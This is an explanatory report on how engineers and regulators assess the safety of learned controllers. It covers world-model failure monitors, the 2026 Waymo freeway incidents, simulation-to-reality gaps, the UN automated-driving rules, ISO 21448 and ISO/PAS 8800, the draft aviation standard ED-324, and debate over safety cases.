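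Akinwande and colleagues write that failures found in world models transfer to real systems, citing *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), but that study tested failure detection rather than transfer. Its world model learned from successful runs of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. A monitor raised an alarm when the model became unusually uncertain about what would happen next in a new run. On nine recordings of real failures, mostly dropped cables, the monitor raised the alarm in 95.1 per cent of cases on average. It also raised false alarms in about 12 per cent of ordinary runs.

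A technician was steering the robot remotely, so those recordings contain no learned controller. The study is evidence that a world model can help detect problems during operation. However, the team did not search the world model for failures and try them on the robot, so it remains unknown whether failures found in a world model would recur on hardware. Ward and colleagues also warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in the operator's behaviour can invalidate the monitor's calibrated alarm threshold.

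### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo's driverless cars show how hard it is to judge safety from one overall number. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

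Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

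The November incidents involved a type of scene that was already known, and they happened after Waymo had taken measures in response to earlier incidents. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, in some incidents passing signs that said the ramp was closed. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that by June there had been more than a dozen incidents, and the company had paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars and prepared a software update.

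Yet Waymo's own analyses report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and the freeway incidents don't contradict them.

Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and a company's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. If their rate everywhere else is 20 per cent of the human average, their overall rate is still only about 21 per cent of it. The company would report 79 per cent fewer injury crashes instead of 80, even though its cars were extremely dangerous at closures.

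Crash figures also count losses rather than hazardous states. A car in a closed lane is in a hazardous state even if it hits no one, and a count of injury crashes leaves out any incident in which nobody is hurt.

The incidents show that cars with a low overall crash rate can still fail to handle a particular type of scene, but not that Waymo's testing had missed closures. A company can know about a problem, test for it and still fail to fix it.

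### What engineers can do about the gap

The most direct way to check for differences between the model and the real system is to run some of the same tests on both. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) did this with search-and-rescue drones, although the software it tested was conventional logic for switching flight modes, not a learned controller. It identified eight genuine failures from 11,160 simulated tests and tried to reproduce six of them in real flights, where four recurred. The other two pointed to a weakness in the simulated geofence, the virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Even a simulator with known flaws can find problems that field tests miss. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight failures in 18 months of ordinary testing, which included hundreds of real flights.

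Comparing only outcomes may not be enough, because a simulator can produce the right outcome by accident. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) recommends that field tests also check intermediate values. For a braking car, a test might check the estimated distance and the braking command as well as whether the car stopped. Such broad checks are uncommon in research on automated driving. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour.

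Shared tests also can't easily support a very low failure rate. Let s be the share of runs that fail in simulation, r the share of those failures that recur in reality, and m the share of safe simulated runs that fail in reality. The real failure rate is

s × r + (1 − s) × m

Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million, and engineers repeat 300 randomly chosen safe runs on the real vehicle without a failure. By the 3/n rule, 1 per cent of the runs that are safe in simulation could still fail on the real vehicle, so the real failure rate could be 10,000 times the simulated one. Zhao and colleagues describe their mathematical treatment of how simulated and real outcomes align as only a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

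Engineers can also widen the model's uncertainty. If the verifier allows any full-braking deceleration between 6 and 7.93 metres per second squared, its proof will cover the wet road too. However, the proof then requires a stopping distance of at least 33.3 metres instead of 25.2 for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, so fewer starting states count as safe. Wider ranges also make the computed sets larger, which leaves more cases undecided. This method only works for quantities that the engineers thought to include.

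A third option is to restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose using test results to set such limits and passing them to a monitor that checks the vehicle during operation. A limit is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it applies. Freeways are marked on a map, so a ban on them is easy to follow, although it rules out many safe journeys. A ban on entering construction zones would be narrower, but the vehicle would have to recognise the zones, and its ability to do so is in doubt.

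Engineers can turn incidents into new tests. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), professional robot testers especially valued generating a set of tests from one known real failure. Varying the tests helps because a fix may work for the recorded incident and fail when an obstacle, such as a cone, is in a different place. However, 37 per cent of the testers said that reproducing a real problem in simulation took a lot of effort, and they wanted software to do it from the robot's sensor data.

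## What regulators and standards require before deployment

Regulators rarely repeat a developer's analyses. For automated driving, they increasingly require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is the central requirement of the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, which a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted on 24 June 2026. In aviation, a committee is drafting a standard that puts more weight on how developers train and test the neural network.

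### The UN rules on automated driving

The rules cover systems that do all of the driving within their operational design domain, including those that need a person ready to take over. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describe what a manufacturer must have:

- a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for safety from development to use on the road, which auditors inspect
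- a description of the operational design domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting
- a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver"
- evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads
- a way to record data and report incidents once the vehicles are in use.

Manufacturers must report incidents such as driving outside the operational design domain and emergency manoeuvres, even if no one is hurt. The rules are written for software that doesn't learn while the car is driving. A manufacturer can still retrain a network and send it to the cars as an update, but the safety case must then cover the new network.

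The safety case must show that the manufacturer has identified the hazards and dealt with them. The manufacturer could use STPA or a fault tree to list the hazards, and falsification results, failure probabilities and proofs to support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An annex to the rules gives analysts some starting contexts. It lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of a road user. Other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

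Manufacturers have to set many of the numerical performance thresholds themselves. Under one provision, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that the rules set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The term "competent and careful driver" has no fixed definition either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal for guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it applies the term. A manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or judge its behaviour directly.

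The choice of reference driver can determine whether an automated car passes. Suppose an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels 15 metres before braking and stops after 43.6 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 58.6 metres and hits the obstacle. If the automated car also hits it, the car fails when compared with the first driver, but a manufacturer who chose the second could call the collision unavoidable.

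### When a simulator counts as evidence

Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. The authority can then ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the driving simulator vendor rFpro, points out that the rules set no accuracy threshold and suggests that this is because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure each simulator. An industry group is working on standard measures.

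EU law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already includes criteria for judging results from virtual tools. They cover five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the operational design domain and the assessment.

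A simulator's fitness for purpose can differ between planning and perception tests, as it did for the small indoor car, so a manufacturer needs to justify each use separately. A proof that replaces the camera with a learned image generator would also need such a justification, and no rule sets how similar generated pictures must be to real ones.

Developers may also have to change the system to run it in a simulator. The University of York describes simulation work on a golf cart whose acceleration control included a learned component. The available tools did not perform as the team expected, and one had many timing problems. Developers must justify any adjustments for the simulator before they can use the results in a safety case. A timing difference can easily matter in a closed loop. If a braking command arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres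 further before it stops.

### Which countries apply the rules

No country had to apply the UN rules in early December 2026. The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. Regulation 185 is for parties to a 1958 agreement, including Japan and the EU countries. In these countries, an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, and an approval in one country also counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

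In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block it. That is unlikely, because the parties that voted in June were unanimous. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

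National plans differ:

| Country | Next step |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | secondary legislation under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Canada | new or amended national safety standards |
| China | approval of its own mandatory standard, which the industry ministry had finished drafting by June |
| United States | a decision on how much of the global regulation to adopt, if any |

Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text of the UN rules into its regulations, so Waymo has no new duty under them to submit a safety case for its cars in California.

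The official guidance on the rules may arrive after Regulation 185 takes effect. It covers hazards, safety cases and simulator credibility without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under October 2026. One would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures are a particular concern with learned controllers, because every car in a fleet may run the same network and make the same mistake.

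### Hazards without a fault

Car manufacturers have international standards for safety analysis. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards the safety of the intended functionality.

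An analyst using ISO 21448 looks for a weakness in the system and a triggering condition that exposes it. With TaxiNet, the weakness was the network's poor handling of shadows, and the triggering condition was the afternoon sun. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | TaxiNet's network sees a clear centreline under cloud | The shadow crosses the picture |
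| Unknown | Conditions nobody tested that the network handles well | Conditions nobody tested that steer the aircraft off the runway |

The shadow was an unknown hazardous scenario to Fremont and colleagues until they found it in simulation. Engineers could then retrain the network or restrict the hours of operation. Falsification is useful because each counterexample turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.

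Developers cannot list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so they have to argue that these are rare enough. ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and a validation target for showing that the system meets it. The developer chooses the criterion and must justify it. For example, the criterion might be that a car brakes dangerously without cause at most once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours of driving without such an event, in conditions that match real use.

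The standard applies to any sensor or algorithm. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that use artificial intelligence. It treats wrong outputs as a possible cause of harm alongside faults, and covers the whole life of the component:

1. Derive safety requirements for the component from those for the vehicle.
2. Set requirements for the data, and check that the training and test sets meet them.
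3. Train the component, test it and look for the causes of its errors.
4. Build an assurance argument from the results.
5. Monitor the component in use and repeat the earlier steps when conditions or the network change.

For a TaxiNet-like system, the first step could use the tolerable estimates that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated. The second could require pictures of runway crossings and pictures taken at every hour of daylight. Someone still has to think of the conditions that matter when setting the data requirements. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a manufacturer can use work done under them in the safety case that the UN rules require.

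### Tracing requirements in aircraft

Aviation has long relied on traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers break each system requirement into more detailed ones until they can write code from them. They trace every piece of code to the requirement it serves, test each requirement, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that no one intended.

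Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why tracing requirements and measuring test coverage don't work for a trained network. A developer can write the requirement "estimate the distance from the centreline to within a metre", but can't link it to any particular group of the network's parameters. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage even if the network is wrong on almost every other input.

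The proposed replacement is a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It introduces learning assurance, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The developer defines requirements for the component, manages the data, trains the model and verifies it. Ordinary software and hardware standards then apply to the version installed in the aircraft, and the developer must show that this version performs as well as the trained model.

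The system-level hazard assessment still determines how strict the development process must be, from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, describes a first edition limited to level C and below. The edition is also limited to networks that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed. TaxiNet's network would meet this second limit, but a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning would not, however well a verifier could bound its behaviour.

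The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A system can meet a threshold on average error and still have lasting errors, such as those from glare, so engineers also need to analyze the closed loop.

After a ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

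The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is mainly concerned about the draft's timing, because it needs the standard for its own rules on AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the network's properties, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A verifier can calculate bounds on sensitivity for some networks. Complete data coverage is realistic for networks with a few numerical inputs, but not for those that take camera images.

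Developers don't have to wait for the standard. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose this function because it is low-risk, since it is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the outputs of the two. TaxiNet has no such reference for checking its output on an arbitrary picture.

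EASA will not at first accept learned components at assurance levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe run-time monitors and formal analysis of neural networks as methods still being explored for certification. A developer with a proof therefore can't assume that EASA will accept it in place of other evidence.

### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of the UN rules see the safety case as a strength. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls it one of "the key features of this landmark regulation" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety." Khastgir also praises the rules for favouring no particular technology or use. A shuttle on a fixed route and a truck on a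 freeway have different hazards, so one set of tests would suit neither well.

The 3/n rule is another reason for some flexibility. It implies that no fixed test of practical size can establish the low failure rates people expect of cars, so a regulator has to consider other evidence too.

William Wallace and Cooper Lohr (2026) of the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports accept safety cases but fear that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". They want independent experts to check each one, and objective criteria for what counts as a competent and careful driver. They are most concerned about the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after deployment. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority reviews the safety case first. Even there, an audit may not be enough. In comments on an EU draft, the European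 Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that authorities should test on the road whether a car follows another country's traffic rules.

Nancy Leveson, the originator of STPA, has made a more basic criticism of safety cases, which is that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had missed serious dangers.

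A developer can understate a learned controller's crash rate in many ways without falsifying anything. For instance, the developer can assume that sensor errors are normally distributed when a heavier-tailed distribution fits the measurements just as well and gives a much higher crash rate. A reviewer who sees only the final crash rate can't detect such a choice. Independent reviewers therefore need access to the disturbance model, the simulator and the failed runs, and enough expertise to repeat the calculation under other assumptions.

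Fixed thresholds leave less room for argument than a safety case, but developers can tune a network to pass a published test. Regulators can combine the two approaches. China's planned standard keeps the UN's mix of simulation, track and road tests and adds standardised scenarios, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). If a required scenario included a closed freeway lane, a car that drove into the closure would fail, however persuasive its safety case. The scenario would not reveal hazards that the test's designers had not thought of.
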